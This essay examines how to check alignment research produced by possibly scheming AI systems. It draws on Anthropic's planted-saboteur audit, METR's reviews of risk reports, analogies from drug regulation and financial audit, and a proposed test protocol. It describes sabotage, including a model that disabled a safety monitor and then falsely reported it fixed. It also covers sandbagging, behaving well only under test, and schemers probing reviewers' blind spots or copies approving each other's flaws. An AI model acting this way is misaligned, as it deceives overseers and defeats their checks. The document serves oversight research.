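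Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew that exactly three were saboteurs. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because Bowman found clear examples of sabotage in the transcripts. In one, Petri had asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model removed the patterns the monitor searched for, so the monitor could no longer detect anything, and then reported that it had fixed the problem.

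### Why the automated audit missed two of them

Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only the most destructive saboteur. Petri had nearly always flagged the other two models' sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. For example, a model that scores 10 for bad behaviour in 1% of its conversations and 2 in the rest averages 2.08, which is hard to tell from the 2 of a model that never does anything terrible. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores, including those that Petri had rated as bizarre.

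A summary that listed the worst conversations as well as the averages might have helped, but somebody would still have had to judge those conversations. One of the benign models, acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false report, and Bowman had to decide whether this was part of a pattern. He looked for other clear examples and found none.

Both benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated audit would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5. The benign models also scored much worse than the released one, however, so Anthropic could have learned from the high averages that something was wrong with all five models, but not which ones were sabotaging it.

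### What three out of three can show

If the audit misses a fraction m of saboteurs like these, the chance that it catches three out of three is (1 − m)³. The largest m that still gives this result a 5% chance is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

At 95% confidence, the audit could still miss up to 63% of such saboteurs. Anthropic would need to catch 29 out of 29 to bring that limit below 10%. The evidence on false alarms is weaker still, because an audit that cleared both of the two benign models could still wrongly accuse up to 78% of benign models.

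The automated audit caught one out of three, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 99% for its miss rate. Based on these counts alone, the human auditor's advantage could be due to chance. The researchers could see where the automated audit went wrong, which is better evidence that the advantage is real.

The miss rate determines how strong the evidence from a clean audit is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its new model is a saboteur, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit misses 5% of saboteurs, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.05%. If it misses 63%, the chance falls only to about 0.6%. Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, but the strength of that finding depended on a miss rate that Anthropic could estimate only very loosely.

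Even the 63% applies only to saboteurs of this type. All three came from the same starting model through similar training, and one person audited them. Auditing another 26 like them would narrow the range but would reveal little about a model that acquired a hidden objective in some other way.

### Why open sabotage is the easy case

A single transcript can expose a saboteur that deletes files or writes down its intentions, but not one that does slightly worse work than it could, because each piece of bad work looks like an honest mistake. If an honest model succeeds at 90% of research tasks and a sandbagging one at 85%, an auditor would need to give each model about 680 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would also need an honest model of equal ability for comparison, which they usually won't have. Treutlein and colleagues write that they haven't seen their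 automated auditors do this kind of investigation effectively.

The saboteurs weren't trained to hide, or to behave differently when they suspected a test, and a scheming model might do both. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well the audit works on models that don't try to evade it. It is still worth doing, because an audit that missed open sabotage would be useless against anything subtler. It also revealed a fault in the automated summaries that Anthropic can fix.

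### METR's reviews of the risk reports

In that experiment, Anthropic built the saboteurs, supplied the auditor and published the result. METR, the nonprofit that estimated Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, has reviewed the company's risk reports from outside since 2025. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low.

The early reviews were fairly favourable. METR (2025) obtained non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation, while reviewing a report on sabotage risk, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. It found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and thought the evidence was generally clear.

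In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's main objections was to a survey of how staff used the company's models. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR noted the section's heavy reliance on non-public evidence but didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

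METR's review of the same section of the August report was the most revealing, because METR could compare the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

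The public wording was true of the central estimate, but it left out a doubt that mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for how much AI accelerates the company's progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this, much as doctors who read only the journals couldn't know what was in the FDA's files.

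METR published the review on November 5, and on November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that the review may have contributed to the announcement. But Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. So it didn't concede METR's point that the July models might already have met the threshold.

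### What METR saw and who set the terms

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on computing power, headcount, the use of AI and benchmark scores, including some for unreleased models. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, and that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

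Anthropic could decline individual requests for evidence and could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used this power, and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted material.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. So no outside party has yet confirmed the company's figures on the share that goes to safety research.

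METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It would probably have inherited any errors in Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, just as a statistician would inherit errors in a drug company's database. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

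Anthropic also gave METR free access to AI models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. If these were Claude models, METR relied partly on Anthropic's own AI to review Anthropic. This probably matters little for estimating how fast benchmark scores are rising, since METR's staff can check the calculations. It would matter much more in a review of whether Claude was scheming, where it would be safer to use another company's model.

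### What the redactions cost readers

The public evidence leaves the estimate very uncertain. METR's main analysis found that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

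METR's figure of about two also rested on the redacted evidence, which included estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's team wasn't unanimous, and readers can't work out who had the better argument. METR did list the important things it had seen but couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Anthropic said the redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or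 could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

This argument is reasonable, because a method for speeding up AI research could help every developer, including careless ones. But a company would want to keep the same method from its competitors even if it were safe to publish, so the stated reason doesn't show that each redaction was necessary. An outsider who had seen the material could say whether each one was, as METR did in 2025. In November METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, Brinsa writes, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

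### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. On independence, Gyges starts from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied. One member of the team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

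METR's finances are more reassuring. It takes no payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and is funded by donations. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months, which should also help with staffing. By contrast, the academic statisticians under *JAMA*'s rule took payment from the company whose trial they checked.

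METR depends on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It still criticised the company publicly in May and November. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have been harsher if its access had been guaranteed.

The hardest objection to answer is that METR lacks authority. It can publish a criticism, but it can't stop a release or compel Anthropic to hand over a document. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, space in its offices and access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident examiners inside banks. Those examiners are backed by a regulator's legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

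The October terms do look better in one respect. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can't veto findings and can require redactions only within predefined categories, though it decides what falls into them. Anthropic has also promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### What state laws will require

Three American states have passed laws that make some of this voluntary cooperation mandatory, and METR has published a guide to them for laboratory staff. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents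 within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

Neither law requires an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require one every year, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, by 2028 Anthropic will have made about as much further progress as it used to make in two years.

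None of these duties seems to depend on whether people or AI produced the evidence. A developer could publish its framework, report every incident on time and still rely on safety tests that its own model had written, run and scored. The Illinois audits are the most likely of the three to catch this problem, depending on what the auditors examine. If they check only that the developer carried out the tests in its framework, they could approve a company whose model had introduced an error into every test. To rule out such errors, they would first have to ask which models had worked on the tests.

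## Which safeguards worked in medicine, and which work against an adversarial AI

The best-supported safeguard in medicine is a complete file of a product's trials, held by someone who can reject the product. It also transfers best to AI laboratories, because software can log every run. Safeguards that rely on a second opinion transfer worst, because in an AI laboratory that opinion often comes from a model very similar to the one being checked.

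### How an AI proposer differs from a drug company

A court can fine a drug company and send its managers to prison. The outside manufacturers, contract researchers and doctors involved in drug development can also lose their licences or go to jail, according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe a gentler incentive. Drug companies earn more from their newest drugs than from older ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for the drugs it is still developing.

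Fines and career penalties don't work directly on a model, which has no money or career to lose. Fining the developer gives it a reason to check its models. The developer can also retrain a model or shut it down, and a scheming model would have a reason to avoid both. But if the developer rarely detects scheming, that threat mainly gives the model a reason to hide its scheming well.

Patients in a drug trial have no reason to help the sponsor, whereas the model under test may be the proposer's successor and share much of its training. A patient who works out that they are on the real drug might report feeling better, but they can't make their liver test come out normal. The model may recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

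Alignment tests rely on proxies, and so do many drug trials. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators in some fields of medicine now approve most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are measures such as tumour growth or blood sugar that stand in for illness and death. But medical researchers can later check a surrogate against a firm outcome, death, as they did for "good" cholesterol in the torcetrapib trial. A developer has no safe way to run the equivalent trial on a powerful model.

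A large phase III trial takes nearly four years and costs roughly $20 million, by the physician's estimate. In Anthropic's August experiment, training a model took about half an hour on one graphics processor. A laboratory can therefore repeat an experiment many times if its result looks suspicious, which medicine can rarely afford to do. Such short, inexpensive runs also let an AI proposer try 150 methods and report only the best. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to be much more expensive to study, since some may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

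Other differences favour the AI laboratory. It can log every run, and it can replay an experiment if it has saved the code, the data and the random seed. It can also train two copies of the same model that differ only in the alignment method. A hospital can't see how a patient who took the drug would have done on placebo.

### The seven safeguards compared

| Safeguard | How it works | Strength of evidence | What it assumes about the proposer | Verdict on transfer |
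|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | The proposer names the outcome publicly before the test | Moderate against p-hacking, weak against publication bias | It can't rehearse the test in private | Good, if somebody else picks the outcome and the record shows every attempt |
| Outside comparison of report with plan | Someone else checks that the report gives the promised outcomes | Strong that it finds discrepancies, weak that it changes behaviour | It departs from its plan when it cheats | Good, and software can do most of the work, but a slanted plan passes |
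| Independent analysis | An outsider reanalyses the data | Weak, because nobody measured how many errors it caught | It distorts the analysis but not the data | Poor, if the analyst is a related model |
| Monitoring committee | Outsiders see the interim results and can recommend stopping | Weak, mostly individual cases | It would exploit interim results, and any harm appears during the test | Good for keeping results secret, poor for early warning |
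| Regulator's complete file | The regulator learns of each trial in advance and can refuse approval | Strong on how much it reveals | It can't run trials off the record | The best of the seven, if the proposer can't alter the log |
| Raw-data access | Outsiders read the original records | Strong in a few cases, with no overall rate | Its misconduct leaves traces in the records | Partial, because a model that behaves well only in tests leaves clean records |
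| Laboratory inspection | Inspectors compare the records with the work itself | Strong in one case of fraud, weak on deterrence | It can't fool a competent inspector on the spot | Necessary, but weak unless separate software repeats the test |

**Preregistration.** A drug company can't cheaply rehearse a large trial, so it has to choose the outcome it will measure before it knows the result. An agent that has already run the experiment in private can preregister the result it knows it will get. In August the agents froze a paper before each run, but they wrote well over a hundred papers for most failures. A laboratory therefore needs to count the attempts and base its decision on data that the agent couldn't practise on. Even then, a scheming agent that wrote its own plan could choose an outcome that misses the flaw it wants to leave in place, so someone else should choose the outcome.

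**Outside comparison.** The Oxford team that compared 67 trials with their plans found many discrepancies, but each check took hours and journals didn't publish most of the team's letters. An AI laboratory can avoid both problems by putting the plan and the results in a fixed format, so that a simple program can compare them in seconds and block any result that doesn't match. This takes little judgement, so the laboratory doesn't need a capable model for it. However, the comparison won't catch a schemer that slants the plan itself and then follows it.

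**Independent analysis.** AI laboratories need someone to redo the arithmetic less than *JAMA* did, because a fixed program can calculate the scores. They still need someone to judge what the scores mean, and independence is hardest to get for that task. A company's statistician and a university's have different employers and usually different training, but two copies of Claude have the same training. The second copy may therefore accept a bad argument for the same reason the first made it.

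Monitoring committees keep interim results from the proposer and stop tests early for harm. The first job is easy to do in software, and it would have stopped the April agent that worked out hidden labels by watching its score change. The second is less promising against an adversarial AI. The committee overseeing the torcetrapib trial could count deaths as they accumulated, but a committee would see no harm if a model waited until after the test to misbehave.

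Of the safeguards used in medicine, the FDA's complete files on drug trials have the strongest evidence behind them, because researchers could compare them with the journals and count the antidepressant trials that were missing from the journals or misreported there. The FDA relies on the law to make companies register their trials. An AI lab can go further by letting agents train models only through a system that logs every run. This should work even against a scheming AI, provided that agents don't write or maintain the logging software.

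The file is much less useful without the power to refuse. In August, a copy of the model under review held that power. The file also doesn't help against sandbagging, because it records everything the proposer tried but doesn't show what the proposer held back.

**Raw data.** The original records of GSK's Study 329 revealed suicidal patients whom the published article hadn't counted. AI laboratories can share their records far more easily than GSK did, and those records can also reveal what a summary misses. Individual conversations exposed two of Anthropic's planted saboteur models that the automated summary had missed, but those models sabotaged openly. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, its test transcripts will be accurate but misleading about how it behaves elsewhere.

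**Inspection.** The inspector at Industrial Bio-Test could check the records against the animals. An inspector of an AI test would examine the scoring code, the access permissions and the saved models. Inspection is necessary because every other safeguard depends on those records being real. But an agent that programs better than the inspector could hide an error in the code that the inspector would miss. Repeating the test on software that the agent has never touched relies less on the inspector's skill, and it adds little work when each run needs little compute.

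These verdicts concern whether the evidence for a method is honest and complete, but Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about what people conclude from that evidence.

### Why errors may be harder to catch even without scheming

The argument that Bowkis and colleagues make doesn't depend on scheming. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety assessment depends on fuzzy judgements about how much each proxy reveals and how the evidence fits together.
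2. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and agents that learn from human feedback will make them too.
3. Reviewers will find the agents' mistakes harder to spot than human ones.
4. The agents' mistakes will also be more correlated, so that many pieces of evidence can fail together.
5. In most fields later experience exposes mistakes, but here a developer may deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the error.

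An assessment clearly needs fuzzy judgements. Bowkis and colleagues support the claim that experts make systematic mistakes with an example from the history of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up this belief only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can share an error for decades and that experiments can eventually correct it.

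They give several reasons why reviewers would miss more of the agents' errors. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people don't notice, and agents make some that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognise an AI-written test as a test from clues that no human reviewer would check for. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully. They may invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect every later study that used it. Eventually, their arguments may become too hard for people to follow.

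The point about training is the strongest of these, because it follows from how developers make models. People also write to please reviewers, so the difference is one of degree, though probably a large one. The point about incomprehensible arguments concerns future models more than current ones. The argument lacks measurements of how often reviewers miss errors in research by AIs and in research by humans. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them.

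To explain correlation, they imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same wrong theory of why models behave as they do, they may together provide very little evidence, even though they look reassuring. Correlation also arises because agents share weights, training data and reward signals, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods. It can change suddenly too. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

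The August experiment provides some evidence that agents' methods cluster. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and that 95% of the methods for reducing power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They attribute this to the dominant approach in the literature. Human researchers read the same literature, so their methods might cluster too, and the figures don't show that agents' methods cluster more.

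Having no safe way to learn from mistakes is a serious problem when researchers judge whether a powerful model is safe. It matters less when they test whether a method reduces sycophancy in a model with 2 billion parameters, because they can discover a mistake later without anyone getting hurt. The argument is therefore strong against relying on AI-written safety assessments, but weaker against letting agents develop individual methods on small models.

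### The reply that benchmarks decide

In their reply to this argument, Chen and colleagues first wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. Their revised paper refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment".

The revision is more accurate because a fallible language model grades the answers on some of the benchmarks.

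The reply has merit, because a persuasive paper can't raise a benchmark score, so training that taught an agent to impress reviewers doesn't help it there. People can also examine a benchmark once, before anyone has a result to defend, instead of judging 1,601 methods one at a time. Benchmarks therefore largely address the worry about hard-to-spot errors when the claim is narrow, such as that a method improved a model's score on a particular test of deception.

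It doesn't show that the score measures what matters, and for deception the improvement was much smaller in the audit than on the benchmarks. A benchmark also can't combine ten results into a judgement about whether a model is safe. No benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has seen yet, or that was too rare in earlier models for anyone to bother measuring. Chen and colleagues list this among the ways automated alignment could go wrong, and suggest training a model to forecast such failures. They also say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

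The two papers disagree less than the reply suggests. Chen and colleagues argue that one kind of alignment research is fairly safe to automate, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that other kinds aren't. A developer would be wrong to treat good results on ten benchmarks as a safety assessment. The reply would also be much less convincing if agents began to write the benchmarks.

### Three reviewers with a shared blind spot

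Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of the flaws in a set of alignment methods. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Now suppose that 15% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all three share. To miss 20% overall, each must miss a fraction x of the remaining flaws, where

0.15 + 0.85x = 0.20, so x ≈ 0.059.

If they are independent outside the blind spot, the chance that all three miss a flaw is

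0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15.

That is about 19 times the figure for independent reviewers, although each reviewer is as good as before. Seven more reviewers of the same kind would leave it at 15%, while one who doesn't share the blind spot would cut it to 7.5%, even if that reviewer missed half of all flaws.

Real models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company.

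Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judged which of two answers was better. They estimated how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as n real ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Its errors had a correlation of 0.21, so it was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was much more accurate on the same kind of question, at 91% to 93%, but its errors had a correlation of 0.56. These three judges were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, although they came from three different companies.

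If the three reviewers in the example had a correlation of 0.56, the blind spot would cover about 12% of flaws, and all three would miss about the same share. This is only a rough guide, because comparing two chat answers is much easier than finding a flaw in research. But the assumed 15% blind spot doesn't look too high.

Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge made correlated errors. The study couldn't establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

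Mixing strong and weak models is more promising. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between strong and weak judges was only about 0.07. Adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On general questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three top models alone. On safety questions, where the top models did much worse, the mixed panel was right more often than they were (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

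A weak judge may underrate a proposer stronger than itself. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, especially those from its own developer. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the correct answer as a mistake.

A laboratory can't rely on a low measured correlation between judges' votes either. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers in one dataset so that judges with a particular weakness failed together. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority verdicts became less reliable.

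All of these figures rest on the assumption that flaws occur at random, but a schemer would choose where to put them. If it could find the blind spot, the chance that all three reviewers missed its flaw would be close to 100%. When the reviewers are copies of the schemer, it can look for the blind spot by showing drafts to another copy and keeping a flaw that the copy misses. The copies might also recognise the flaw and approve it anyway. Against an adversary, the average miss rate is therefore less informative than the miss rate for the kind of flaw that reviewers find hardest to detect.

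### What the critics of the analogy get right

Carpenter and Ezell examined proposals for an AI agency similar to the FDA. They define the FDA's approach as mandatory testing combined with the power to veto a product. They say this approach works when the regulator can identify the product and the company behind it, can see that tests are taking place, and knows which harms to look for.

Advanced AI meets these conditions poorly. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but people can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may change the risk. Doctors have decades of statistics on liver damage from drugs, but AI could cause harms that nobody has imagined. A small or foreign laboratory might also develop a model without telling the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They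 don't conclude that approval is impossible, and point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

Enforcement is much easier inside a single company, because a laboratory that tests its own model knows exactly which version it is testing and controls the computers. But the missing indicators are as much a problem for the laboratory as for a regulator, because neither has an agreed measurement that would reveal a scheming model.

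*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* makes a separate criticism, that drug testing is designed to prevent accidental harm and not to stop people from using a drug against others. AI developers therefore need to look elsewhere for protection against adversaries. The criticism is right about drugs but less so about the companies that sell them. Medicine has no experience with a drug that behaves differently during its trial, but it has a great deal of experience with sponsors that mislead people, and most of the safeguards in the table exist because of them.

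Companies can market a drug only for the patients and uses they have tested it on, and changing the drug means new studies. According to the essay, AI developers generalise too freely from their safety results. This concern applies to alignment methods, so a method that reduces deception in one small model needs a new test before a developer relies on it in a larger one.

### Where financial audit fits better

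A drug trial tests a product, whereas a financial audit checks whether a company's account of itself is true. An audit is therefore a better comparison than a trial for METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and for any check on how a laboratory runs its tests and who can overrule the results.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system based partly on this model, with four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice. At higher levels, auditors get more access to confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees the firms that audit American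 public companies. Some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they have an interest in the proposal.

A well-known weakness of financial audit is that the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Other inspectors made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

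Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The reforms cut false reports by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. The same auditors reported more honestly at factories under the new system than at factories under the old one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the reforms together, so they can't tell which mattered most.

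The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat provides stronger evidence than medicine has on how to keep a checker independent, because the researchers assigned the safeguard at random. It supports having someone other than the company under review choose and pay the reviewer. Repeating a random share of tests without warning should also take an AI laboratory few resources. But the auditors were people who cared about their income and feared losing their licences, and there is no reason to expect a scheming AI reviewer to respond the same way. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than alignment.

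Continuous supervision of AI developers can be compared with bank supervision. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter. Anthropic has given similar access to six METR employees. There are thousands of banks and only a few leading AI developers, but the difference in scale is still large.

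Supervisors also give banks stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope in a crisis. Carpenter and Ezell compare these to red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. Both cover only what somebody has thought to include. The stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't consider a severe enough fall in house prices, and red-teaming could likewise miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

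## A test protocol for an alignment method proposed by an untrusted AI

Suppose an automated alignment researcher reports that its new method cuts a model's deceptive answers from 30% to 20%. An answer counts as deceptive if the model says something under pressure that it treats as false when not under pressure. The developer needs a test whose result it can trust whether the automated researcher is honest, careless or scheming. Such a test can settle only this claim, not whether the model is safe.

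*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing design, a procedure for auditing results from AI research agents. It is meant to work even if whoever claims a result acts strategically. An independent authority approves the plan and holds a sealed test, and every audit that starts counts, even if nobody finishes it. But the researchers ran their trial audits themselves, without such an authority, on problems unrelated to alignment. Nobody seems to have tested the design on an agent that was trying to cheat.

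A protocol for alignment methods could borrow from that design and from drug regulation, and divide the work like this:

| Step | Who is responsible | What an AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explore freely | The proposer, on computers that log every run | All of the exploring, none of the logging |
| 2. Select one candidate | The proposer | Make the choice |
| 3. Freeze the plan | People who gain nothing if the method passes | Draft it, but not choose the outcome or the failure threshold |
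| 4. Write and hold the tests | An outside group | Draft scenarios, if the model is unrelated to the proposer |
| 5. Run the test once | A fixed program that the proposer didn't write | Nothing |
| 6. Analyse the transcripts | People, helped by models from several developers | Label answers and flag problems |
| 7. Plant flaws | A separate team | Invent flaws, if no copy of it is a reviewer |
| 8. Repeat at production scale | The developer's staff | Run the training, on logged computers |
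| 9. Publish the result | The registry, automatically | Draft a summary, but not leave anything out |
| 10. Decide | A body that can refuse | Nothing |

### Free exploration and a single candidate

During exploration the agent can try any method, as long as the computers record each run's code, data, random seed and score. The best evidence for keeping such records comes from the FDA's files, which revealed antidepressant trials that were never published in a journal. Anthropic's August system nearly met this requirement, since it kept a paper for each of its 1,601 methods. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, also kept every failed attempt and limited how often the researchers could modify the system.

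In this protocol, nobody fixes the plan until the agent has finished exploring. This addresses a common objection to preregistration, that fixed plans stifle discovery. There is good reason not to fix a plan on the first day. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* says that committing to a type of model in advance can be "needlessly restrictive", and Anthropic's April agents did worse when they had to follow a prescribed workflow.

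Researchers can still follow up a surprise if they label the follow-up honestly. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents do, the researchers froze their criteria before running any of the models reserved for the final test. They later ran two Claude models, reported those results in full and left them out of the confirmatory totals. An agent that notices something unexpected in its final results can do the same and then ask for a new test.

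Once the agent has explored enough, it selects one method. The 20% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because it is the best of many noisy scores. The remedy is a confirmatory test, which is a single test of an already selected method, fixed in advance and run on fresh data.

This works only if the agent has a limited number of attempts. A useless method has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour, so if the agent submits 20 useless methods, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). Ning and colleagues set a total error budget in advance, and each audit uses up part of it as soon as it starts. A laboratory could, for example, divide the usual 5% among ten confirmatory tests and hold each to a 0.5% threshold. Each test would need to be about 70% larger, which seems reasonable for ten attempts.

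### What the frozen plan has to settle

Before the test, the developer puts the plan in a dated record that nobody can edit. The primary outcome is the share of scenarios in which the model gives a deceptive answer. The control is a copy of the same model trained the same way but without the new method.

The plan must also specify how to count refusals. A model can't lie when it refuses to answer, so a method could cut deceptive answers from 30% to 20% just by making the model refuse one question in three. The plan could count each needless refusal as a failure or set a separate limit on needless refusals.

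The failure threshold should cover side effects too. Suppose the method fails unless deceptive answers fall significantly, and also fails if the test can't rule out a loss of more than 5 points on ordinary tasks. The side effect is harder to check than the main outcome. For a task with a score of about 70%, ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 1,300 prompts for each model, assuming the method does no harm and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that. Chen and colleagues used far fewer prompts in August, and a method for reducing reward hacking passed their check even though the model lost 10 points on school maths.

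Standards for reporting AI tests have begun to require such thresholds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. It gives full credit only to reports that also say whether the developer preregistered those criteria, publicly or with a credible third party. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a step-by-step protocol in which evaluators register a plan before collecting data and explain any departures from it in the final report. The paper also makes the comparison with drug companies, noting that they often buried evidence of side effects.

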